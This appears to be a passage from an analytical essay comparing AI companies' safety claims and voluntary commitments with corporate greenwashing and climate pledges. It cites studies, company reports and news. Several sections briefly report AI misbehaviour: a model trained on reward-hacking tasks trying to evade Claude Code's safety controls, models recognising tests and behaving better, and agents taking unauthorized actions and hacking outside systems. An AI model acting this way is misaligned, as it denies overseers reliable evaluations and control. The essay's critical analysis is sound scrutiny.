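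An early example was Adept, a start-up that planned to train AI to use every software tool in the world. It described this as the safest path to general intelligence. Its argument seems to have been that the work would teach its models about people's preferences. That may be partly true, as Chevron's advertisements were, but the work would mainly make AI more capable.

AI companies also set targets without saying how they would meet them. OpenAI's November proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people still lacks details. Without them, it resembles a net-zero pledge with no plan for the next five years.

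A developer can also take credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. If a model scores better on a safety test because it is more capable, and the developer presents the score as the result of safety work, the claim has the same fault as a carbon credit for protecting a forest that nobody was going to cut down.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

In *Safetywashing*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities measured how often this problem could arise. They first scored 26 chat models for general ability. They converted each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to a common scale, then calculated the weighted average that best captured the differences between the models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test results.

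They then ranked the models by general ability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank the same on safety as on ability, except that the top two are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9, or 90 percent. A result near 100 percent means more capable models nearly always score as safer, while a negative result means they tend to score as less safe.

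| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82 percent |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81 percent |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79 percent |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people equally | 33 percent |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31 percent |
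| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67 percent |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88 percent |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability. The researchers named Google DeepMind as a developer that had reported such a result as a safety measure. The result came from the part of a bias test whose questions contain enough information to settle the answer. Scores on that part had a 77 percent correlation with general ability. The test's designers had included it mainly for comparison with ambiguous questions.

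Two measures of the same quality can give very different results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 70 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives the first model 0.21 and the second about 0.05 because it also rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20 percent for a measure of calibration alone. A developer that wanted to show progress could choose to report the Brier score, much as an oil company can choose to report emissions per barrel.

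An improvement on a safety test that correlates highly with ability can still be valuable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in some ways, even if its developer did no special safety work. The correlation also can't show what caused the improvement, since developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. The researchers therefore recommended reporting every new safety test's correlation with ability, and said developers should claim progress on safety only when it exceeds what greater ability would bring.

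A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, a problem that has become more serious since 2024 and that comparing rankings can't detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. If so, a good score, even on a benchmark unrelated to general ability, might show only that the model can recognise a test.

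### What companies leave out of their reports

Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages but may still be incomplete. As Ball (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The August report makes eight numbered claims about the danger that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. One is that the expected harm from problems Anthropic already knows about is low. The report covers some unreleased models as well as those on sale, which is a little like an oil company counting scope 3 emissions. Because the claims are numbered, critics can say exactly which one they reject. But Anthropic chose the claims, the evidence and the passages to black out. In one section Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the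 assessment, and that review can hardly count as independent. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that by October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had questioned the report's methods.

Ball's own example is about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. On September 1, Anthropic published a study of a model it had deliberately trained on 80 tasks known to reward cheating. When researchers gave this model a hard mathematical proof in Claude Code, it tried to get around the tool's safety controls in 38 percent of sessions under one set of instructions and 86 percent under another. Before the training, the rates were 0 and 2 percent. Yet Claude Code's security page for users describes attacks by outsiders and does not mention that the model itself might try to evade the controls.

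As Ball acknowledges, the study doesn't show that the version customers use behaves this way, so the omission is not clearly misleading. Still, the case shows that a company can be open with researchers without giving customers the same information.

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company could reduce this problem. Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators that they can publish their findings without its editorial control. Who chooses the evaluators also matters. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June proposal for a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that a company couldn't choose the most lenient one. The carbon market suggests that this would not be enough. Evaluators would also need strict standards, which AI companies should not write alone.

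### Courts and regulators

On October 23, 2025, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies had misled consumers on its French website. The company had presented itself as a major player in the energy transition and spoken of reaching carbon neutrality by 2050 while continuing to expand its oil and gas business. The court ordered TotalEnergies to remove the statements but rejected complaints about how the company promoted natural gas and biofuels. Three campaign groups had brought the case more than three years earlier, which gave the company time to benefit from the claims before the ruling.

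The European Union has since tried to make some of these claims easier to challenge. A directive adopted in 2024 requires member states to apply new bans from September 27, 2026. Companies may not advertise their future environmental performance without a detailed, realistic plan that an independent expert regularly checks, or call a product carbon neutral because they bought offsets. A second proposal would have required companies to have many green claims verified before using them, but it stalled in June 2025, when the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

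Lawmakers could adapt both bans to AI. A developer that advertised future safety would need a plan outsiders could check, and one that advertised a better safety score would have to show that the improvement did not come simply from a more capable model.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation. To prove deception, the FTC would generally have to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to their decisions.

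The FTC's power to demand documents may matter more for AI than it would have in the French case. The Paris court could compare TotalEnergies' claims with oil and gas plans that were already public. The best evidence about a model's safety is often in internal tests and incident records, which campaigners can't obtain by themselves.

Investors may provide another check. Mowshowitz noted in October that Anthropic had filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. American law lets investors sue over important false statements or omissions in a prospectus, but such cases are hard to win. In 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that ExxonMobil had misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules.

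### When companies say less

A company that fears accusations of greenwashing may stop talking about its climate goals, a practice called greenhushing. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies. Nearly a quarter of those with emissions targets based on climate science did not plan to publicise them. The survey measured intentions and doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits was the reason, and South Pole sells carbon credits and services to companies that want to make climate claims. Still, if companies hide even their sincere goals, outsiders can't compare them or notice when a company misses one.

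Enforcement discourages honest companies less when courts are better at telling them from dishonest ones. Suppose publishing a claim is worth $5 million to a company, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $50 million.

| | Chance of losing a lawsuit | Average cost | Does the company publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claim | 40 percent | $20 million | No |
| Honest claim, accurate courts | 2 percent | $1 million | Yes |
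| Honest claim, unreliable courts | 15 percent | $7.5 million | No |

Enforcement removes misleading claims and leaves honest ones if courts judge accurately, but companies stop making either kind if courts are unreliable. Judges can check a statement about oil production fairly easily, but they may struggle to decide whether a model is "safe", so the risk of silencing honest companies is probably greater in AI.

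The risk is greatest when a company discloses bad news. Ball could criticise the security page for Claude Code only because Anthropic had published its experiment with the cheating model. A company that never ran the experiment, or kept the results secret, would have avoided the criticism. Regulators should therefore treat a misleading advertisement much more harshly than an incomplete report of a problem the company discovered itself.

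They can also require some information from every company. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argued that a legal duty to publish safety frameworks would stop companies from withdrawing them as models became more powerful. California and New York have since adopted such duties, as Amodei noted in June. Companies under these duties can't avoid scrutiny by staying silent, though they can still write as vaguely as the law allows.

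### Checking one claim

The same faults recur in green claims and safety claims, so a reader can test either with a few questions:

1. What does the claim cover, and what does it leave out?
2. Would the same thing have happened anyway?
3. How large is it compared with the rest of the company's business?
4. What would show that the claim was false or the promise broken?
5. Who outside the company can check it, and can they publish what they find?
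6. Does the company tell its investors the same thing?

On November 30, 2026, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with AI development.

The claimed pause covers only general release. By itself, it doesn't stop Anthropic from training new models, using them internally or offering them to selected customers. It therefore does little about the danger of using AI to build more capable AI, which happens inside the company. Anthropic's separate 14-day wait before such use addresses part of that danger.

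The effect of the pause depends on whether Anthropic had a new model ready to sell. A company that holds back an existing model gives up sales, while one with nothing ready gives up very little. Whether or not it had one ready, Anthropic can keep selling its older models, so the pause affects its growth more than its current income. An earlier delay is stronger evidence that the company gave up sales. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months.

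Anyone can see whether Anthropic releases a new model, so the company would find it hard to break the pause secretly. Telling when the pause should end is much harder, because "keeping up" with AI development is vague. The embedded evaluators could help, since they have begun work and can publish what they find.

Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion ahead of its planned share sale. A short pause would be consistent with that estimate of the whole market, but not with a promise to investors of rapid growth from new models in the next few months.

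The claim is therefore believable as a statement about releases, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's models have become safer. It would be much stronger if the company said when it would otherwise have released its next model and which tests that model must now pass first.

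## Whether voluntary commitments hold when they become costly

A company can make a promise honestly and still break it once keeping it becomes expensive. Chemical makers, electric utilities, oil companies and banks have made voluntary public promises, and researchers have compared some of these promises with what the companies did afterwards. AI companies have made similar promises since 2023 and have already rewritten several.

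### Joining without improving

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical companies feared strict new laws. In the late 1980s their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a programme its members had to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and the transport of chemicals, but the association didn't punish those that failed to do so.

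King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, polluted more than similar companies that did not join, and then improved more slowly. They took data on toxic releases from a public Environmental Protection Agency register, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The data ran from 1987 to 1996, covering years before and after the programme began. The industry association that ran the programme had not expelled anyone for breaking its codes.

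Members may have differed from other companies in ways that this comparison missed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for that in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. This may be because membership reassured regulators and neighbours, who then put less pressure on the plants. The association began to require certification by outsiders after the years the two studies cover.

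Electric utilities had their own programme, the Climate Challenge, which was part of President Clinton's climate plan. Participants signed agreements with the Department of Energy to limit their emissions, and each company chose its own measures. *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) compared participants with other utilities from 1995 to 2000 and found no significant difference overall.

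The average combined two groups of participants that behaved differently. Utilities that joined early cut their emissions more than outsiders did, while late joiners did little beyond signing. For example, if early joiners cut emissions by 6 percent and an equal number of late joiners let theirs rise by 2 percent, the average cut among participants would be 2 percent. If outsiders also cut theirs by 2 percent, the programme would appear to have no effect. Early joiners had faced more political pressure in their home states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. Late joiners faced less pressure but could still use the programme's good reputation.

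### Why free riders join

Suppose membership of a programme gives a company a reputational benefit worth $5 million a year. The promised work costs a clean company $2 million and a dirty one $12 million. If inspectors catch a member that hasn't done the work, the programme expels it and it loses that year's benefit.

| | Joins and does the work | Joins and does nothing, no inspections | Joins and does nothing, 60 percent chance of expulsion |
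|---|---|---|---|
| Clean company | Gains $3 million | Gains $5 million | Gains $2 million |
| Dirty company | Loses $7 million | Gains $5 million | Gains $2 million |

Without inspections, even the clean company earns more by doing nothing. Inspections lead it to do the work, but the dirty company still joins without doing the work, because expulsion only takes away a benefit it never earned. The dirty company stays out if expulsion also costs it $4 million, for example in lost customers, because it would then lose $400,000 on average by joining.

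Idle members also give active ones less reason to continue, because membership is worth less to every company once the public notices that many members do nothing.

### BP's production target

In August 2020 BP promised to produce 40 percent less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019, a far larger cut than its main competitors were offering. Production would fall from about 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to about 1.5 million. The target excluded BP's stake of nearly 20 percent in the Russian oil company Rosneft.

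The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and BP had just reported a huge quarterly loss and halved its dividend. But prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and BP earned a record profit of about $28 billion that year. In February 2023 it reduced the promised cut to 25 percent. Its chief executive, Bernard Looney, said people wanted energy that was secure and affordable as well as cleaner.

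Looney left that September. Elliott Management, an investment fund known for demanding changes at companies, then built up a stake of nearly 5 percent. On February 26, 2025, Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, abandoned the target altogether, saying BP had gone "too far, too fast". BP now planned to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, and it reduced its planned spending on cleaner energy by over $5 billion a year.

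The cost of keeping a promise to produce less oil depends heavily on the oil price. Suppose a company leaves a million barrels a day in the ground, and each would have cost $35 to produce. It gives up $3.65 billion of profit a year when oil sells for $45 a barrel, and nearly $24 billion, more than six times as much, when oil sells for $100.

BP's promise had some effect while it lasted. The company's production in 2024 was about a tenth lower than in 2019. But BP had set the target itself and could lower it without anyone's permission. Its shareholders were best able to punish it for doing so, and by 2025 many of them wanted the target dropped.

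### The banks that left together

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations support, and grew to more than 140 banks. Each member promised to bring the emissions of the companies it financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. Republican officials in several American states accused the banks of conspiring against the fossil fuel industry and threatened to investigate them.

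Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on December 6, 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By January 7, the other five of the six largest American banks had left too. Canadian and Japanese banks went next. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rule that tied their targets to 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC, UBS and Barclays still left that summer. The alliance closed in October.

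Most of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets. The loss to the climate may have been small, because Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) found in *Business as usual* that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to polluting industries more than other banks had. BP dropped a promise because keeping it meant giving up profit. The banks left even though they had hardly changed their lending, because membership had become politically damaging and there was no penalty for leaving.

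### What AI companies did with their first promises

Sixteen companies signed the safety promises that the White House first obtained in July 2023. Seven signed that month, eight in September and Apple a year after the first group. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers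 scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI had the highest total, 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple had the lowest, 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They did best on marking audio and images as made by AI, averaging 92 percent, but many earned those points because their models didn't produce audio or images.

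| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk named in the promises | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

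All 16 companies did the things that took little effort, such as joining a forum, or that helped them sell their products, such as describing their models' abilities. Few could show that they had shown a government confidential material or given a safety team authority over a product.

The study counts only what companies disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company did something but didn't disclose it. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their models. But some of the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises.

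The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group. This resembles the difference between early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies already worked in ways that fitted the promises. Some of the later signers barely develop their own models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applies to them.

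### How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in those frameworks. Since each company writes its own framework, it can also change the limits.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying its usage rules could deal with that danger. It also cut its risk levels from four to two, "high" and "critical", and added research on newer dangers, such as models that hide their abilities or copy themselves. The most important change was a new clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to check first that the competitor's release had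 altered the risks, and to remain more careful than the competitor.

Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework. In February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability and began to cover models that deceive their developers. But it noted that some precautions lose much of their value if other companies don't take them. In September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that manipulate people and extended its safety reviews to some models used only internally. It presented the changes as the result of better research into the risks.

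A stronger framework doesn't guarantee that the company follows it. In March 2025 Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British members of parliament later accused Google of breaking the Seoul promises. Google had called the release experimental, so the dispute was partly about what counts as a release.

Anthropic made the largest retreat. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025 it dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard for its next level of models, and eight days later it applied the narrower standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had been the only company in the study of the White House promises to disclose a programme against insider threats.

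In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company would still consider a delay if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral promises no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also blamed the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities and the lack of progress on regulation. The title of Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026) reflects the critics' view.

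In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them. A report that warns of danger is a weaker safeguard than a promise to stop, but these reports have had some value. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Outsiders could not have raised that objection if Anthropic had published nothing.

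During the same week in February, Anthropic kept another promise despite serious consequences. The Pentagon demanded that the company drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which The Next Web lists among the company's troubles of 2026. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so the refusal also brought in customers.

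The bans differed from the promise to pause in two ways. First, anyone could tell whether Anthropic had given in on the bans, but the company itself judged whether its safety measures had fallen behind. Second, the bans still had a point when a competitor was willing to do the work, whereas Anthropic decided that a pause would be pointless if everybody else kept going. OpenAI's clause on competitors and Google DeepMind's remark about precautions rest on the same reasoning. Competition therefore does the most to weaken the promises that are most important for preventing a catastrophe.

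### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up:

1. Controls inside the company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
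2. An internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, though it left open making the measures law later. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person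 board to oversee AI safety.

The accord improves on the 2023 promises by requiring outside auditors to check each company's controls. It falls short of the precise, publicly verifiable promises that Wang and colleagues had recommended, because the auditors report to the company's board, not to the public, and each company chooses its own auditor. Responsible Care shows what can happen when members face no penalty, and VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement of the accord two months after the signing.

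### What happened to the promise of outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the best early test of the AI companies' latest promises, because two companies made almost the same promise about them and carried it out differently. In his September essay, Amodei promised to give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

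Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consultancy Accenture within a week. Each company expected to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with AI companies. In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links this step to both Amodei's essay and the accord.

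On November 5, METR published its first findings from this access, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could speed up the race. But the removals also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. METR did at least negotiate the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

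OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to escape human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

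In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the internal messages in which employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This could discourage employees from reporting a problem that their managers want to hide.

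OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for choosing strong evaluators when nobody forced it to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not the stronger promise Altman made on September 12. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only the accord.

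So Altman's promise shrank within about two months, before it had cost OpenAI much. OpenAI says it will expand the programme, and it may still do so. If the four organisations leave on schedule and nobody replaces them, the programme will look more like the late joiners' participation in the Climate Challenge.

### Delays the companies chose themselves

A promise to delay a model is more expensive to keep. After several incidents in which its models acted without permission, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks. It also stopped outside tests of those models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the time the company announced the pause on September 1. OpenAI had announced a similar pause earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic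 pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to follow its mission. Its later six-week delay in training its next model supports this claim better than the summer pause does, because Anthropic announced the delay before any new accident. Anthropic also faced pressure from its staff. VandeHei and Allen reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their strongest models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Skilled researchers can leave for a competitor, so their disapproval may hurt a company more than any other penalty for breaking a safety promise.

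OpenAI has put off its planned sale of shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions", as Altman put it. The delay could protect it for a while from investors like those who pressed BP. But Basu reported that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will want a return too. On the day Altman spoke, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before its models began hacking outside systems.

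All of these delays lasted weeks or months, and each company decided when its delay began and ended. No company has yet had to keep delaying while a competitor took its customers. BP also kept its target fairly easily as long as oil was cheap.

### Turning promises into law

Voluntary promises can prepare the way for law, which defenders consider their main value. A company that tries out a practice shows that the practice is possible, and legislators can then require it of every company. The 2023 promises to the White House were meant to last only until regulations covered the same subjects.

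Large developers had been publishing safety frameworks by choice, and since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required them to publish one and follow it. The law also requires them to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which the leading companies already did in some form, and to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. New York's amended law has similar requirements. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

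SB 53 makes it harder for a company to secretly ignore a promise, but it leaves most of a framework's content to the company. A developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law allowed.

Promises can also take the place of law. The Global Climate Coalition used voluntary measures to argue against binding ones, and Trump presented the accord as a reason for the industry to police itself. Atlas Daily reported that the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that the race between AI companies might not have escalated if they had pushed earlier to make their commitments law. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for such a law, but they signed the accord before Congress had passed one.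 The accord will help if legislators copy its four layers into a statute, but do harm if they treat it as a substitute for one.

### When promises held

Companies most often kept promises that cost little or helped their business. Expensive promises lasted longer when outsiders could penalize the company for breaking them. The early joiners in the Climate Challenge faced political pressure at home, and DuPont acted on its 1970s promise only after it came to expect a law. The four carmakers that agreed with California in 2019 to keep cutting emissions signed legally binding agreements the next year, so they could not simply leave as the banks did.

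These cases suggest a simple condition:

a company keeps a promise if: cost of keeping it < chance of being caught breaking it × loss if caught

Suppose a safety delay would cost an AI company $1 billion, and being caught breaking its promise to delay would cost it $3 billion in lost customers and staff. If outsiders have a 20 percent chance of noticing, the expected loss from breaking the promise is $600 million, so the company breaks it. Embedded evaluators might raise that chance to 80 percent, which would bring the expected loss to $2.4 billion and lead the company to keep its promise.

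Now suppose a competitor releases a better model and the cost of the delay rises to $4 billion. The company breaks its promise even if it is certain to be caught or, more likely, announces a revised promise, saying that circumstances have changed. A fine of more than $1 billion could prevent that, as could a rule that made the competitor wait too, but better evaluators can't.

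## How AI companies have kept their own climate pledges

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta made public promises about their greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2021. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the four companies rushed to build data centres for AI, which made those promises far more expensive to keep. By late 2026 none of them had formally dropped its main pledge, but all were emitting much more than when they made their pledges, and Meta was openly reconsidering its deadline.

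### Four pledges and what followed

A company reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits, and becomes carbon negative when it removes more.

| Company | Pledge | Emissions in base year | Emissions in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030 (made in 2021) | About 8 million tonnes (2019) | About 14.5 million tonnes | +81 percent |
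| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 (made in 2020) | 12.9 million tonnes (2020) | 20.3 million tonnes | +58 percent |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 (made in 2019) | 51.2 million tonnes (2019) | 80.9 million tonnes | +58 percent |
| Meta | Net zero in 2030 (made in 2020) | Base year 2021 | 11.9 million tonnes | Indirect emissions up over 105 percent |

The Microsoft figures come from the company's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) and cover fiscal years that end in June. Google's 81 percent rise comes from ESG Dive, and its 2025 total comes from *Google’s Carbon Emissions Fall, But AI Makes Its Net-Zero “Moonshoot” Goal Harder*.

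Google says on its website that it still aims to halve its emissions from the 2019 level by 2030 and pay for the removal of the rest. Halving them would mean going from 14.5 million tonnes to about 4 million in five years, a cut of about 23 percent every year. In 2025 its emissions rose 18 percent. The company has admitted that the goal is "getting harder", and Notebookcheck reported in 2025 that Google had moved the net-zero pledge from its website to the appendix of its environmental report.

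Google's chief executive described the company's plan to run on carbon-free energy as a "moonshot" in 2020, so Cruz (2026) is a little unfair to Google in complaining, in *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, that climate goals have turned into "moonshots". Meta's language has changed more. Facebook wrote in its original announcement, *Net zero carbon*, that it was "committing to reaching net zero" in 2030. Meta now calls its 2030 goals "big bets designed to guide our strategy".

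On November 19, 2026, Meta became the first of the four to announce that it was re-evaluating its net-zero deadline. Its executives blamed the speed of AI growth and long waits to connect clean power to the grid (Clancy, 2026, *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*). Meta's emissions had risen 45 percent in a year.

In July, Microsoft reaffirmed its goal of becoming carbon negative, which will require it to pay for a great deal of carbon removal. *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante et réduit de 80 %* (Loupia, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had cut its purchases of removal credits by 80 percent from a year earlier. From April to June, Microsoft spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure. If removal cost $200 a tonne, cancelling out all of its emissions would cost about $4.1 billion a year, a tenth of what it spent on AI in those three months, though it might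 not find enough reliable removal at that price. When reports of a pause in buying appeared in April, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer told S&P Global that the company was still building on its existing removal projects.

Amazon's later deadline makes its pledge the easiest to keep for now. Amazon says it always expected emissions to rise before they fell, and it emphasises that emissions per dollar of revenue have dropped 38 percent since 2019. An oil company does the same when it advertises emissions per barrel. Amazon's emissions per dollar of revenue rose 3 percent in 2025, the first increase since 2019 according to GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom*. Amazon also delivers parcels, so AI isn't responsible for all of the growth in its total emissions. Capital goods, which include new buildings and equipment, account for almost half of that growth in 2025.

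### How a data centre on gas power can report zero

The totals above depend on how companies count electricity. A wind or solar farm earns a certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces and can sell the certificate separately from the power.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity from a gas-burning grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its electricity causes 40 tonnes of emissions. The owner then buys certificates for 100 megawatt-hours from a wind farm in another region. Under the "location-based" method, which uses the local grid's emissions, the owner reports 40 tonnes. Under the "market-based" method, which counts the certificates, the owner reports zero, though the local gas plant has burned just as much gas.

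The certificates may still help if the owner's money made a new wind farm possible, since that farm could prevent 40 tonnes of fossil fuel emissions elsewhere. If the farm would have existed without that money, the certificates don't reduce emissions, and neither does a carbon credit for a forest that was never in danger.

For the largest companies, the gap between the two methods runs to millions of tonnes.

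| Emissions from electricity | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
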